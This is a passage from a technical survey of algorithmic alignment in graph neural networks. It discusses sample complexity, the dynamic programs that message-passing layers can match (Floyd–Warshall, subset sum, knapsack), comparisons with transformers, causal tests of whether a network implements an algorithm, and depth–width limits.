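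Parameter sharing is harder to separate from alignment. One GNN layer applies the same message module to all 625 ordered pairs of treasures, including each treasure paired with itself, so each training example gives the module 625 inputs, while a Deep Set's first module gets 25. The definition of alignment partly accounts for sharing, since a separate module for each pair would multiply n, and therefore M, by hundreds. But the experiments include no GNN with separate modules, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from sharing and how much from comparing objects in pairs.

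*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) gives a theoretical result suggesting that structure can help even when nodes do not share an update rule. It studies distillation, in which a small model learns from a large trained one. The small model is a GNN that stores one bit per node and updates it with a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that may differ from node to node. Le and Weber assume that a linear function can read certain simple pieces of the algorithm from the large model's internal vectors. Under this assumption, the number of examples needed is polynomial in the size of the trees and the number of nodes. An ordinary decision tree for the whole graph would need more than polynomial size just to determine whether a path of at most two edges joins two given nodes. However, the running time of their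 method grows exponentially with the number of nodes, and Le and Weber leave open whether sharing or symmetry would reduce it.

The experiments don't measure the effect of the third factor, aggregation, because all of Xu and colleagues' GNNs sum their messages. The exhaustive-search network takes a maximum, but it also differs from the GNNs in the rest of its structure, so comparing them doesn't isolate that effect.

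Mohsenvand later isolated this factor in a task close to the first one, picking the highest-priority item from a set. A network trained on sets of at most 16 items with a soft count, which gives every item some weight, was right on only 42% of sets of 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand replaced the soft count with an exact one and left the trained weights unchanged, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size. The modules had learned the right comparisons, and the errors came from the soft count. The experiment varied input size rather than the number of training examples, but it shows that a low score need not mean that the modules failed to learn.

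### GNNs against transformers

An MLP is a weak baseline for a GNN on graph problems. Later studies have mostly compared GNNs with transformers, which are not limited to passing information along edges. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) trained a 60-million-parameter transformer and several GNNs on questions about random graphs. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the transformer and for the GNN that did best overall, which has a learned message module.

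| Task | GNN, 1,000 examples | GNN, 100,000 | Transformer, 1,000 | Transformer, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node degree | 99.4 | 99.8 | 31.6 | 91.7 |
| Cycle check | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Connectivity | 94.0 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 98.0 |
| Shortest path | 66.8 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 97.1 |

Computing a node's degree, the number of its neighbours, takes one round of counting. On this task, the GNN trained on 1,000 examples beats a transformer trained on 100,000, as alignment predicts.

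On shortest paths, the theory's standard example, the GNN is 9 percentage points more accurate than the transformer with the smallest training set but 24 points less accurate with the largest. Which network needs fewer examples depends on the target accuracy. The GNN needs fewer to reach 65%, but only the transformer reaches 90% within 100,000 examples. Sanford and colleagues write that the GNN stays ahead of small transformers on larger training sets, but in their own figures it falls behind.

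This result doesn't contradict Theorem 3.6, which sets no minimum number of examples for the transformer and applies to a GNN only if it has the right structure. A GNN with fewer layers than a path has edges cannot trace the whole path, however many examples it sees. The result counts against the looser claim that GNNs need fewer examples than transformers to learn shortest paths. Sanford and colleagues conclude that GNNs have the advantage on local tasks with little data, and that transformers do better when the answer depends on distant nodes.

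The type of GNN also matters. With 100,000 examples of the node-degree task, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums its neighbours' vectors without a message module, scored 37.8%, and the graph convolutional network (GCN), which scales them by node degree, scored 9.4%. All three designs pass messages along edges, so resembling a dynamic program is not enough to predict how well a GNN will learn.

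A transformer with 11 billion parameters reached 92.8% on shortest paths after only 1,000 examples. It had already been trained on a huge amount of text, so this result doesn't show how many examples its architecture needs.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space* (2025) had networks place points on a grid to satisfy geometric constraints. A GNN exceeded 90% accuracy on grids of up to 80 × 80 points, while a transformer reached 90% only on a 10 × 10 grid with at most two constraints. *GraphBench* (2025) found that no architecture was best on all its algorithmic tasks. A transformer adapted to graphs did better than GIN on minimum spanning trees, the problem that Prim's algorithm solves. GIN's results on that task changed noticeably with the random seed, so a learning curve from a single training run could be misleading.

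### Differences between algorithms and between training sets

Few studies count the examples needed to reach a fixed error. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* counted them for a GNN with a 1% error target and found that Prim's algorithm needed more than Dijkstra's or breadth-first search. The amount of computation in each step doesn't explain this, because Prim's compares edge weights directly, whereas Dijkstra's must first add each weight to a distance. The paper suggests that Prim's is harder because its steps are not local, but Dijkstra's also searches the whole graph to choose the next node. Training one GNN on Prim's and Dijkstra's together increased the number of examples needed, even though the two algorithms have similar steps.

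The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), accuracy on grid-shaped graphs approached 100% as the graphs grew, because larger grids gave more pairs of nodes to train on. Graphs made of separate chains had too few connected pairs.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where more examples can make learning worse. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide connectivity on graphs whose diameter, the largest distance between two nodes, is at most 3^L, so two layers are enough for a diameter of 9. Training graphs within this limit push the network towards the correct algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the network towards a shortcut based on node degrees. If most of the training graphs exceed the limit,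 adding more of the same kind only strengthens the shortcut. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

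## Which dynamic programs match a message-passing layer

Xu and colleagues write that a GNN with enough layers can learn any dynamic program from few examples if the program's update function is simple, such as a sum, minimum or maximum. Their main example is Bellman–Ford. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) objected that one example cannot support a claim about such a varied class of algorithms. They pointed out that researchers had already needed special GNN designs for many algorithms.

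The broad claim that message-passing networks align with dynamic programming depends on three conditions. Each subproblem needs an object in the network to carry its vector. Each subproblem must receive messages from the subproblems it depends on. The operation that combines their answers must be easy for the aggregation and the modules to implement. Bellman–Ford on a road map meets the first two conditions automatically, because its subproblems are the towns and its dependencies are the roads, but many other dynamic programs do not.

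### The graph of subproblems

Dudzik and Veličković split a dynamic program into three operations. "Expand" lists the subproblems that a given problem depends on, "score" computes a candidate answer from each, and "recombine" merges the candidates. In Bellman–Ford, expand lists a node's neighbours, score adds the edge weights, and recombine takes the minimum.

Expand also defines a graph. Its nodes are the subproblems, and an edge runs from each subproblem to every problem that uses its answer. The survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that a GNN can run the dynamic program on this graph, with each node's vector holding the current answer to one subproblem. In this sense almost every dynamic program matches some GNN. In practice, though, the network's input is usually the problem's own objects, such as towns or a list of numbers. The graph of subproblems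 can be far larger than this input, and building it can be a large part of the work.

Another obstacle is that the two procedures use different arithmetic. Neural networks multiply and add real numbers, while dynamic programs typically use tropical arithmetic, which adds numbers and takes minimums, with infinity as an extra value. Dudzik and Veličković avoid the mismatch by describing only how values move, without specifying the operations applied to them.

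### Copying, combining and collecting

Their description is a diagram of four finite sets joined by three arrows, which they call a polynomial span:

`inputs W ←i− arguments X −p→ messages Y −o→ outputs Z`

The sets are lists of places where values can sit. The arrow i gives the input that each argument comes from, p gives the message that each argument belongs to, and o gives the output that each message goes to. Values then move through the diagram in three steps:

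1. The pullback copies values. Each argument takes the value of its input, so one input can supply many arguments. The values move against the direction of i, hence the name.
2. The argument pushforward combines all the arguments of one message, using an operation written ⊗.
3. The message pushforward combines all the messages for one output, using an operation written ⊕.

Dudzik and Veličković call the three steps together an integral transform. In Bellman–Ford, ⊗ is addition and ⊕ is the minimum. The example graph has 4 nodes and 5 edges, and each edge carries messages both ways, so there are 10 directed edges.

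| Set | Contents for Bellman–Ford | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | a distance and a zero for each node, a weight for each edge | 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 |
| Arguments | a distance and a zero for each node, the sender's distance and the weight for each edge | 2 × (4 + 10) = 28 |
| Messages | one for each node and one for each edge | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Outputs | a new distance for each node | 4 |

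The zeros are the weights of edges from each node to itself, as in the version by Nerem and colleagues. In round 2, node b has distance 1. The pullback copies this 1 to b itself and to the edges from b to s, a and t. On the edge to a, the argument pushforward adds the edge's weight of 2 to get 3. Node a also receives 4 from s, infinity from t, and its own old distance of 4. The message pushforward takes the minimum, which is 3.

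As with any aggregation, the order of the messages must not matter, but repeated values must count separately. The arguments of a message may have an order, since sender and receiver can play different roles. ⊗ must also distribute over ⊕, as multiplication does over addition. With plus as ⊗ and minimum as ⊕, for example, min(4, 3) + 1 equals min(4 + 1, 3 + 1). This rule lets node a pass on only its best distance to t instead of the length of every path it has found. A set with two such operations is called a semiring. The real numbers with multiplication and addition are another example.

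A message-passing layer has the same form. It computes each message from the sender's vector, the receiver's vector, the edge's features and a single vector for the whole graph, then aggregates the messages at each receiver. According to Dudzik and Veličković, this correspondence also explains why earlier networks for such algorithms worked well with maximum aggregation.

The layer also applies an MLP to every message, and this step is not part of the transform. The diagram therefore determines only which values can be combined, not how hard the MLP's function is to learn. Theorem 3.5 addresses that difficulty for some functions.

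### Floyd–Warshall needs triples of nodes

The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the shortest distance between every two nodes of a graph. It keeps a number D_ij for each ordered pair, and in round k it allows paths to pass through node k:

`D_ij(new) = min( D_ij , D_ik + D_kj )`

Suppose the rounds on the example graph take the nodes in the order s, a, b, t. The distance from s to t starts at infinity. In round a it becomes 4 + 1 = 5, while the distance from b to t falls from 5 to 2 + 1 = 3. In round b the algorithm adds the distance from s to b, which is 1, to this new 3, so the distance from s to t falls to 4. Rounds s and t change no distances.

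With 64 nodes, the algorithm keeps 4,096 distances, but an ordinary GNN has only 64 vectors. Each vector could hold a whole row of the table, but it would then have to grow with the graph, and each message module would have to perform 64 additions at once. This puts a loop inside a module, which alignment is meant to avoid.

A GNN with one vector per pair of nodes solves the storage problem, but the new D_ij depends on the sum D_ik + D_kj, and an ordinary message carries only one sender's distance. If the two distances arrived as separate messages, the minimum would keep the smaller one and discard the other. The network must combine them in one message before taking the minimum, which requires a message for every triple of nodes.

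The difficulty comes from the algorithm rather than the problem. Running Bellman–Ford once from each node produces the same table, and each run matches a layer with one vector per node.

Dudzik and Veličković compared two designs that keep vectors for edges as well as nodes. Both build on PGN, which at the time had the best results on more CLRS-30 tasks than any other network. Their graphs are fully connected, so every pair of nodes has an edge. The V² design, named after the set of node pairs, reuses each edge's message as the edge's new vector. The V³ design also computes a message for every triple of nodes, using the vectors of the three nodes, the three edges between them and the whole graph. It updates each edge by aggregating these messages over the third node. The table gives test accuracy in percent on CLRS-30, averaged over eight seeds.

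| Algorithm | V² | V³ |
|---|---|---|
| Floyd–Warshall | 8.0 | 17.3 |
| Longest common subsequence | 52.9 | 67.2 |
| Matrix chain order | 70.9 | 74.6 |
| Bellman–Ford | 80.1 | 77.7 |
| Breadth-first search | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Mean of the edge-centred algorithms | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| Mean of the other algorithms | 35.4 | 36.3 |

An algorithm counts as edge-centred here if its output or an intermediate state includes predictions for edges. Matrix chain order, which finds the multiplication order that takes the least computation for a row of matrices, has the same triple structure as Floyd–Warshall. Its subproblems are segments of the row, and it tries every point where a segment can split in two.

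The differences mostly match the prediction. Triples help edge-centred algorithms most and do not help Bellman–Ford or breadth-first search, whose subproblems are nodes. V³ is also the larger network, because it adds triple messages to everything in V². Size alone would probably have helped the other algorithms too, but they gained only about one point on average.

Even so, 17.3% on Floyd–Warshall is a poor score for a network with the right structure. In a separate experiment with smaller networks, V³ raised Floyd–Warshall accuracy from 80% to 90% on graphs from the training distribution, but only from 7% to 9% on the larger test graphs. On insertion sort, it made almost no difference on the training distribution but raised accuracy from 15% to 25% on longer lists. None of these experiments varied the number of training examples, so they don't measure sample complexity.

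Later networks also use triples of nodes. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (2022) limited each triple's message to eight numbers, because 64 nodes form 262,144 triples. FloydNet, by Yu and colleagues, updates the vector for each pair of nodes using every possible middle node, and scores above 95% on Floyd–Warshall.

FloydNet's layers do not follow Floyd–Warshall's rounds, however. A Floyd–Warshall round uses one middle node, while a FloydNet layer considers all of them at once and takes a learned weighted average. Its structure is closer to a different dynamic program:

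`D_ij(new) = min over k of ( D_ik + D_kj )`

Each round of this program joins two paths from the previous round, so L rounds cover paths of up to 2^L edges. The example graph takes two rounds instead of four, and a graph of 64 nodes takes six instead of 64. To imitate a true Floyd–Warshall round, a layer of this kind would have to ignore every middle node except one. Yu and colleagues say that their layer does not execute the algorithm's ordered steps.

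A suitable structure also doesn't ensure that training finds the right rule. Mohsenvand's network, which updates pairs through a third item in the same way, still makes some of its largest errors on optimal search trees, where sorted keys must be arranged to make the average search as short as possible. The textbook solution is a dynamic program over segments, much like the one for matrix chain order. Mohsenvand attributes the errors to gradient descent failing to find the recurrence.

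### Subset sum and knapsack

The claim by Xu and colleagues that dynamic programming cannot solve subset sum rests on the problem being NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. The claim is wrong, because subset sum has a standard dynamic program. Let R[i][c] be true if some non-empty subset of the first i numbers adds up to c. Then

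`R[i][c] = R[i−1][c] or R[i−1][c − x_i] or (c = x_i)`

Each new number x_i can be left out, added to an earlier subset, or taken alone. For the numbers 3, −5 and 2, the only subset sum after one number is 3. After two numbers, the sums are 3, −5 and −2. Adding 2 to −2 gives 0, so a subset with sum 0 exists.

This is consistent with NP-hardness because the table's size depends on how large the numbers are. In the experiment of Xu and colleagues, six numbers between −200 and 200 can have sums from −1,200 to 1,200, so each row has 2,401 entries. Three more digits per number would make the table about a thousand times larger while barely lengthening the input. Computer scientists call such algorithms pseudo-polynomial. For six numbers, checking all 63 non-empty subsets is much faster than filling in the table, but for 30 numbers in the same range, the table needs about 360,000 updates, while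 exhaustive search has to check more than a billion subsets.

The program even fits the general form `Answer[k][i]` that Xu and colleagues give, where k counts the numbers considered so far, i is the partial sum, and "or" is a maximum over zeros and ones. Their GNN did not match it because it had one node for each of the six numbers, while the program has an answer for each of the 2,401 possible sums. A GNN with a node for every sum could match it, using an edge from c − x_k to c in round k, where x_k is the kth number. The GNNs' failure is therefore consistent with alignment, but NP-hardness is the wrong explanation for it.

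Supplying those edges would do much of the work in advance, since the network would only have to copy values and take a maximum. Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025), in *KNARsack*, left more for the network to learn. They studied the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight is at most a capacity C. If item i has weight w_i and value v_i, the best value for the first i items and capacity c is

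`dp[i][c] = max( dp[i−1][c] , dp[i−1][c − w_i] + v_i )`

where the second option applies only if the item fits. Suppose that the first item has weight 2 and value 0.5, and the second has weight 3 and value 0.6. With capacity 5, the second round compares 0.5 with 0.5 + 0.6 and takes both items, for a total of 1.1.

Their GNN has one node for each capacity from 0 to C, and it processes one item per layer. Every node connects to every other, and each edge is labelled with the difference between its two capacities. All differences of 9 or more share one label. For an item of weight 3, the network must learn to use the edge labelled 3 that comes from the lower capacity. When the nodes had only ordinary position numbers instead of these edge labels, the predicted tables were blurred. A second network then works backwards through the table to recover the chosen items.

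Požgaj and colleagues trained the networks on at most 16 items and capacities of at most 16. They also adapted the method to subset sum, replacing the capacity with the target sum. The table gives the percentage of instances solved exactly. The direct network predicts the chosen items from the input without building a dynamic programming table.

| Items | Capacity or target | Knapsack, direct | Knapsack, with table | Subset sum, direct | Subset sum, with table |
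|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 38.5 | 90.1 | 35.4 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 16 | 3.1 | 61.5 | 38.0 | 99.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 54.2 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 9.4 |

On subset sum, the network still solves 99% of instances when the input grows from 16 to 64 numbers, which adds rounds. Raising the target from 16 to 64 adds nodes, and the network then loses its advantage over the direct network. On knapsack, results get worse with more items and even worse with a larger capacity.

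The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right nodes, because the table-building network also trained on the table's intermediate rows and the direct network did not. The results varied widely too. For 32 numbers and a target of 32, the standard deviation across three seeds was 42 percentage points.

Small errors in the table matter a great deal. On knapsack with 64 items and capacity 64, the network scored 0.86 out of 1 on deciding whether to take each item, but it solved no instance exactly. Replacing the second network with a fixed procedure for reading the table didn't help.

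The arithmetic was also difficult because adding items raises the best total value, so larger problems produce numbers outside the training range. Požgaj and colleagues removed the bias terms and normalisation from the table-building network, so that multiplying all the item values by 10 multiplies its predicted totals by 10. After such a change in scale, its decisions still scored 0.99 on problems of the training size, while the ordinary network's score fell from 0.99 to 0.46.

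*Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) changes the arithmetic more radically, with a transformer whose attention uses maximum and addition instead of weighted averages. The paper proves that this transformer can reproduce a dynamic program of this kind exactly, with one input position per subproblem and one layer per round. The theorem concerns expressive power, not training. It also requires as many attention heads as subproblems, so for knapsack the network would have to grow with the capacity.

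In the experiments, a longer input means more numbers or items, not more subproblems, so the theorem's construction does not describe the trained networks. On subset-sum inputs longer than those in training, the new attention scored 80%, against 18% for ordinary attention. A sharper maximum alone may explain the gain, even if the network does not match the table of partial sums.

### What the diagram can and cannot predict

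A practical test for a match, based on Dudzik and Veličković's categorical account, is to list the subproblems, note which answers each one needs, and check which answers must be combined in one message. If the network lacks a set that the algorithm needs, such as the triples in Floyd–Warshall, the diagram shows what to add.

The test can also qualify other claims of a match. Xu and colleagues describe the simulation of moving objects as a dynamic program. Each round first finds the next time at which the force between any two objects changes, then updates every object to that time. This time is the minimum over all pairs of objects, but one layer of a fully connected GNN can give each object only the times for pairs that include it. A second layer has to spread the earliest time to all the objects, so a round takes at least two layers unless the network has a separate output for the whole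 graph.

However, the diagram does not distinguish dynamic programs from other algorithms, or fast algorithms from slow ones, since exhaustive search for subset sum also fits it. For six numbers, the inputs are the numbers themselves, the messages are the 63 non-empty subsets, and there are 192 arguments, because each number belongs to 32 subsets. The argument pushforward adds up each subset, an MLP checks whether the sum is zero, and the message pushforward takes the maximum of these results.

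Dudzik and Veličković also offer no counterpart to M, the number of examples in the original definition, so their account cannot rank two networks that both fit. They rely on Xu and colleagues for the link between alignment and sample complexity and prove no bound of their own. They make no claim about which function training will find. Nerem and colleagues do prove a result about this, but only for Bellman–Ford and for networks whose training loss is low enough. *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles* (2023), a follow-up to the categorical work, adds conditions under which nodes can update at different times.

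### Algorithms beyond dynamic programming

*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the results on GNNs and dynamic programming important but says they remain tied to particular architectures and kinds of algorithm. Some recent work covers other kinds, such as *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), which applies primal-dual methods to NP-hard problems. These methods improve a solution together with a bound on how good any solution can be. The network also trains on optimal solutions from integer programming, so it can learn from better answers than an approximation algorithm would give.

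Le and Weber define alignment for local-iteration algorithms, which keep one bit per node and recompute the bits in rounds. They treat alignment as a property of a trained network's internal vectors rather than its architecture, so two networks with the same layers can differ in alignment. Under the original definition, two networks with the same layers and training method always have the same alignment.

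Mohsenvand gives an exact criterion for when a network can solve constraint problems, where the task is to decide whether variables can take values that satisfy a list of conditions. For each pair of variables, the network records which combinations of values it has ruled out, and it updates that record through each of the other variables. For conditions on two variables at a time, Mohsenvand proves that such a network can decide a class of problems at every size exactly when the class has bounded width, meaning that checking small groups of variables for contradictions always settles the answer.

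Two-colouring, which asks whether a graph's nodes can be given two colours so that neighbours differ, has bounded width. After training on instances with at most 32 variables, the network was right on every test instance with 500 variables. Parity equations, which require the sum of three variables to be even or odd, do not have bounded width. The network cannot decide whether a system of these equations has a solution, whatever its weights or number of layers, and in the experiments its answer did not depend on whether a solution existed.

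A computer can nevertheless solve parity equations quickly with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations. Subset sum is NP-hard, yet its dynamic program fits a GNN with one node per partial sum. A problem's difficulty therefore doesn't determine whether a network's structure matches an algorithm for it.

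## Whether alignment predicts the algorithm and its number of steps

A GNN that learns to find shortest paths may not be running Bellman–Ford, even if it can simulate that algorithm with modules that each need few examples to learn. Another algorithm may solve the same task with modules that are about as easy to learn.

The definition of alignment allows any module functions that generate the function g, which is only the map from inputs to answers. Strictly speaking, a GNN therefore aligns with the shortest-path function, and Bellman–Ford is one way to show this.

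Theorem 3.6 assumes sequential learning, which supplies the correct intermediate outputs as labels. The proof uses these labels to keep every module's output close to the correct one, so a network trained this way would follow the chosen algorithm. The exact-execution guarantee of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues also depends on labelled instructions. In end-to-end training, the labels cover only the final answers, and any set of module functions that produces those answers fits equally well. Theorem 3.6 therefore doesn't show that a network trained end to end would follow the chosen algorithm.

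Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, call this problem the algorithmic alignment gap. An architecture can match an algorithm even when the trained weights have no clear relation to it. In the five-parameter GNN of Nerem and colleagues, for example, each layer performs a Bellman–Ford round when all three weights are 1. If the weight on edge lengths is 0 instead, the same layer spreads the source's value of 0 to every node it can reach, which tests connectivity and ignores distance. For networks that classify image textures, Zhang and colleagues start training from weights that implement a known algorithm and limit how far training can move them.

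Even a fixed training set may not determine the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Small changes in the settings or the initial weights led to qualitatively different algorithms, and some networks ran several in parallel. Alignment cannot predict such differences between training runs, because it is defined for a network and a training method, not for particular initial weights.

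### Three senses of "implements"

A claim that a network implements an algorithm can be about the network's outputs, its intermediate values or its causal structure. The table shows what each sense means for a network that is supposed to run three rounds of Bellman–Ford on the four-node example graph.

| What must match | Test on the example graph |
|---|---|
| Outputs | The network outputs 4 for t. |
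| Intermediate values | The vectors after the second layer encode a distance of 3 for a. |
| Causal structure | Changing the encoded distance of a from 3 to 2 changes the output for t from 4 to 3. |

Le and Weber use the output sense, in which a network computes a graph algorithm if the two agree on all inputs of a given size. Wittig and colleagues also treat an algorithm as a map from graphs to numbers, so their guarantee for Bellman–Ford limits the error in the final distances. The output sense does not distinguish Bellman–Ford from Dijkstra's algorithm when no weight is negative, because both return the same distances.

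Le and Weber's alignment condition concerns intermediate values. It requires that a linear function with weights of limited size can read pieces of the algorithm from the network's internal vectors. Some restriction on the function is necessary, because an unrestricted one could compute these values itself. The input contains all the edge weights, so a sufficiently powerful function could compute a's distance after round 2 even from an untrained network's vectors, provided that they still carried the input.

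A network can also store a value without using it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore require the network and the algorithm to respond in the same way to interventions. Changing a state of the network and letting it run must give the same result, after translation, as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Philosophers had earlier proposed that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions agree, but critics replied that far too many systems would then qualify.

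A common test copies a value from one run into another. Suppose a second graph has the same edges as the example, but with weight 1 on b–a and weight 3 on a–t. In this second graph, a has distance 2 after round 2, and the final distance of t is 5. The experimenter runs the network on the original graph but replaces the part of its state that encodes a's distance with the same part from the second run. Bellman–Ford would add the original weight of a–t to the copied distance, giving t a distance of 2 + 1 = 3. Neither graph has 3 as its correct answer, so this output would be good evidence that the network uses the stored value as the algorithm does. A network that stores the distance but doesn't use it would still output 4.

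A network can causally match an algorithm even when some of its layers have no counterpart in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues construct a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. It implements a circuit that checks whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are equal, then compares the results. In the first hidden layer, a separate pair of units represents each equality by having equal values when the inputs are equal. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

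The causal test has a problem similar to that of the unrestricted reader. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex. With such translations, language models with random weights passed the intervention test perfectly on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. A match is therefore more informative when the permitted translation is simpler. Sutter and colleagues also found that perfect matches needed less complex translations as training progressed.

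More than one algorithm may also correctly describe the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found that several algorithms causally matched the same network. A network is called faithful if its intermediate computation matches the reference algorithm as well as its output, so anyone making that claim has to specify the translation between network and algorithm and the interventions used to test it.

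### Four layers where Bellman–Ford needs seven

In the monster trainer game of Xu and colleagues, it would be wrong to infer from a GNN's alignment with Bellman–Ford that it runs that algorithm. The shortest paths have three to seven edges, in equal proportions, so Bellman–Ford needs up to seven rounds. A GNN with seven layers reached 95% accuracy, but one with only four layers reached 94%.

Four rounds of Bellman–Ford find the route with the lowest total weight among those with at most four challenges. That is enough for the 40% of games whose shortest path has length 3 or 4. A four-layer network that ran one round per layer would fail on most of the other games, getting them right only through ties and lucky guesses. The four-layer network isn't simply running Bellman–Ford from the trainer's position.

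Xu and colleagues explain the result by a search from both ends. One copy of Bellman–Ford computes distances from the source, and a second copy, which follows the edges backwards, computes distances to the target. After k rounds, the algorithm adds the two distances at every node and takes the smallest sum:

`answer = minimum over nodes u of ( from_source[k][u] + to_target[k][u] )`

Each half of the path can have up to k edges, so k rounds cover paths of up to 2k edges. Four rounds cover eight, which is enough for every game. On the four-node example graph, two rounds give these distances:

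| Node | From s, two rounds | To t, two rounds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| a | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| t | 5 | 0 | 5 |

After two rounds instead of three, the smallest sum is 4, which is the correct distance. Both a and b give this sum because both lie on the shortest path. At this point, the forward search alone still gives a distance of 5 for t.

A GNN can easily accommodate this algorithm. Each node stores two distances instead of one, computing each message takes two additions, and the readout, which already combines information from all the nodes, finds the smallest sum. This explains how four layers could be enough. But Xu and colleagues report no measurements of the trained network's internal vectors, so it is unknown whether they contain the backward distances. The search from both ends is a hypothesis devised afterwards to fit the accuracy figures. If the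 four-layer network had failed, ordinary Bellman–Ford would have explained the failure just as well.

*Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković, 2023) presents the hypothesis as a finding. It says that Xu and colleagues observed their model learning to compute shortest paths from both ends in parallel, but they observed only its final answers.

### How far information travels

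Whatever algorithm the network runs, it needs a minimum number of layers. Information travels one edge per layer, so on a road map, a nine-layer network cannot correctly compute the distance from the source to a town ten roads away, regardless of how much data it is trained on or how wide its vectors are.

This limit depends on how many edges apart nodes are, which can be smaller than the number of rounds in Bellman–Ford. In the example graph, t is two edges from s, although the shortest path by weight has three edges. After one layer, the vectors of a and b can each contain the weights of all their node's edges. After two layers, t's vector can contain all five weights in the graph. If the vectors are large enough, t's update module could compute the answer, 4, by itself, without a backward search. But that module would have to solve the whole problem, which alignment is meant to avoid.

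Loukas (2019) proves a more general version of this in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*. The diameter of a graph is the most edges needed to get from any node to any other. A GNN with at least as many layers as the diameter can compute anything a computer can compute from a connected graph, provided every node has a unique label, the vectors have unlimited width and the modules can compute any computable function. The proof equates the GNN with a network of computers that exchange messages of any length in synchronised rounds.

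Limited width makes the requirement much stricter. Loukas uses known results about computers that can send only short messages to show that for shortest paths, some graphs with n nodes need a depth d of at least

`d = Ω( √( n / (w · log² n) ) )`

where w is the number of entries in each node's vector, and Ω means "at least a constant times this, for large n". Apart from the logarithm, four times as many nodes double the required depth, and four times the width halves it. The bound holds even for approximating the distance within a constant factor, and even though the diameter of these graphs grows only as log n. The difficulty is that too much information has to pass through too few connections.

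Bellman–Ford may need n − 1 rounds, far more than the lower bound on layers, so the bound does not rule out faster algorithms. The bound is for the worst case, so ordinary road maps may need fewer layers. It also applies to networks without a readout. With a sufficiently powerful readout, one layer can be enough, because each node can pass information about its neighbors to the readout, which can then reconstruct the graph and solve the problem.

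Loukas tested the trade-off between depth and width by training 240 GNNs to detect cycles of four edges in graphs with 8 to 44 nodes. The networks had between 5 and 20 layers and widths of 2, 10 or 20. Accuracy depended strongly on the product of depth and width, and almost every network with a large enough product solved the task, whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. If two networks with different numbers of layers can solve the same task, at most one of them can match a given algorithm's rounds layer for layer. The experiment does not show that the theoretical bound is tight, since smaller networks might have succeeded with better training.

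### When every node is a neighbour

In the monster trainer game, every object is connected to every other, so information crosses the whole graph in one layer and the limit from distance does not apply. The universal approximation result of Xu and colleagues holds for a GNN of any depth, so networks with fewer than four layers must do poorly because of training, not because of a limit on what they can represent.

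Theoretical work on transformers, in which all positions can also exchange information directly, shows how the depth they need depends on their width. Sanford and colleagues prove that depth logarithmic in the input size is enough for connectivity, even when the width grows much more slowly than the input. If a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true, such a transformer also needs at least logarithmic depth. Their construction for shortest paths has logarithmic depth too, but it needs a width slightly above the square root of the input size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough for connectivity on inputs of size n. For n = 1,024 this is 38 layers, while spreading information along a path of 1,024 nodes one edge per layer would take 1,023.

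A wide enough transformer doesn't need even logarithmic depth. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) considers the task of deciding whether a graph is one cycle of n nodes or two cycles of n/2. Under the same conjecture, narrow transformers need logarithmic depth for this task. If the width grows in proportion to n, two layers are enough, because attention can collect all n edges in a single vector and an MLP can then solve the problem. All these results are about which networks exist, and gradient descent may not find these solutions.

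### Algorithms that update one node at a time

A layer updates every node at once, but many algorithms change only a few values per step. When a person adds 1 to 999 by hand, the carry moves through the digits one at a time. If each digit is a node and each layer performs one step, the layer has to change one digit and leave the others unchanged, which means computing the identity function for those nodes.

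*Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles* argues that leaving inactive nodes unchanged is a burden, since the identity function is not trivial for a network to learn. Small errors also accumulate. If each idle layer increased a stored number by 1%, the number would reach about 2.7 times its original value after 100 layers. An algorithm with a simple update rule for the active node may therefore still be difficult for a GNN because of all the inactive nodes.

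The paper asks when the timing of updates makes no difference. A node has a state, an incoming message changes the state, and the change may cause the node to send something to its neighbours. Let m•s be the state after message m arrives in state s, and let δ_m(s) be what the node then sends. For two messages m and n, the requirement is

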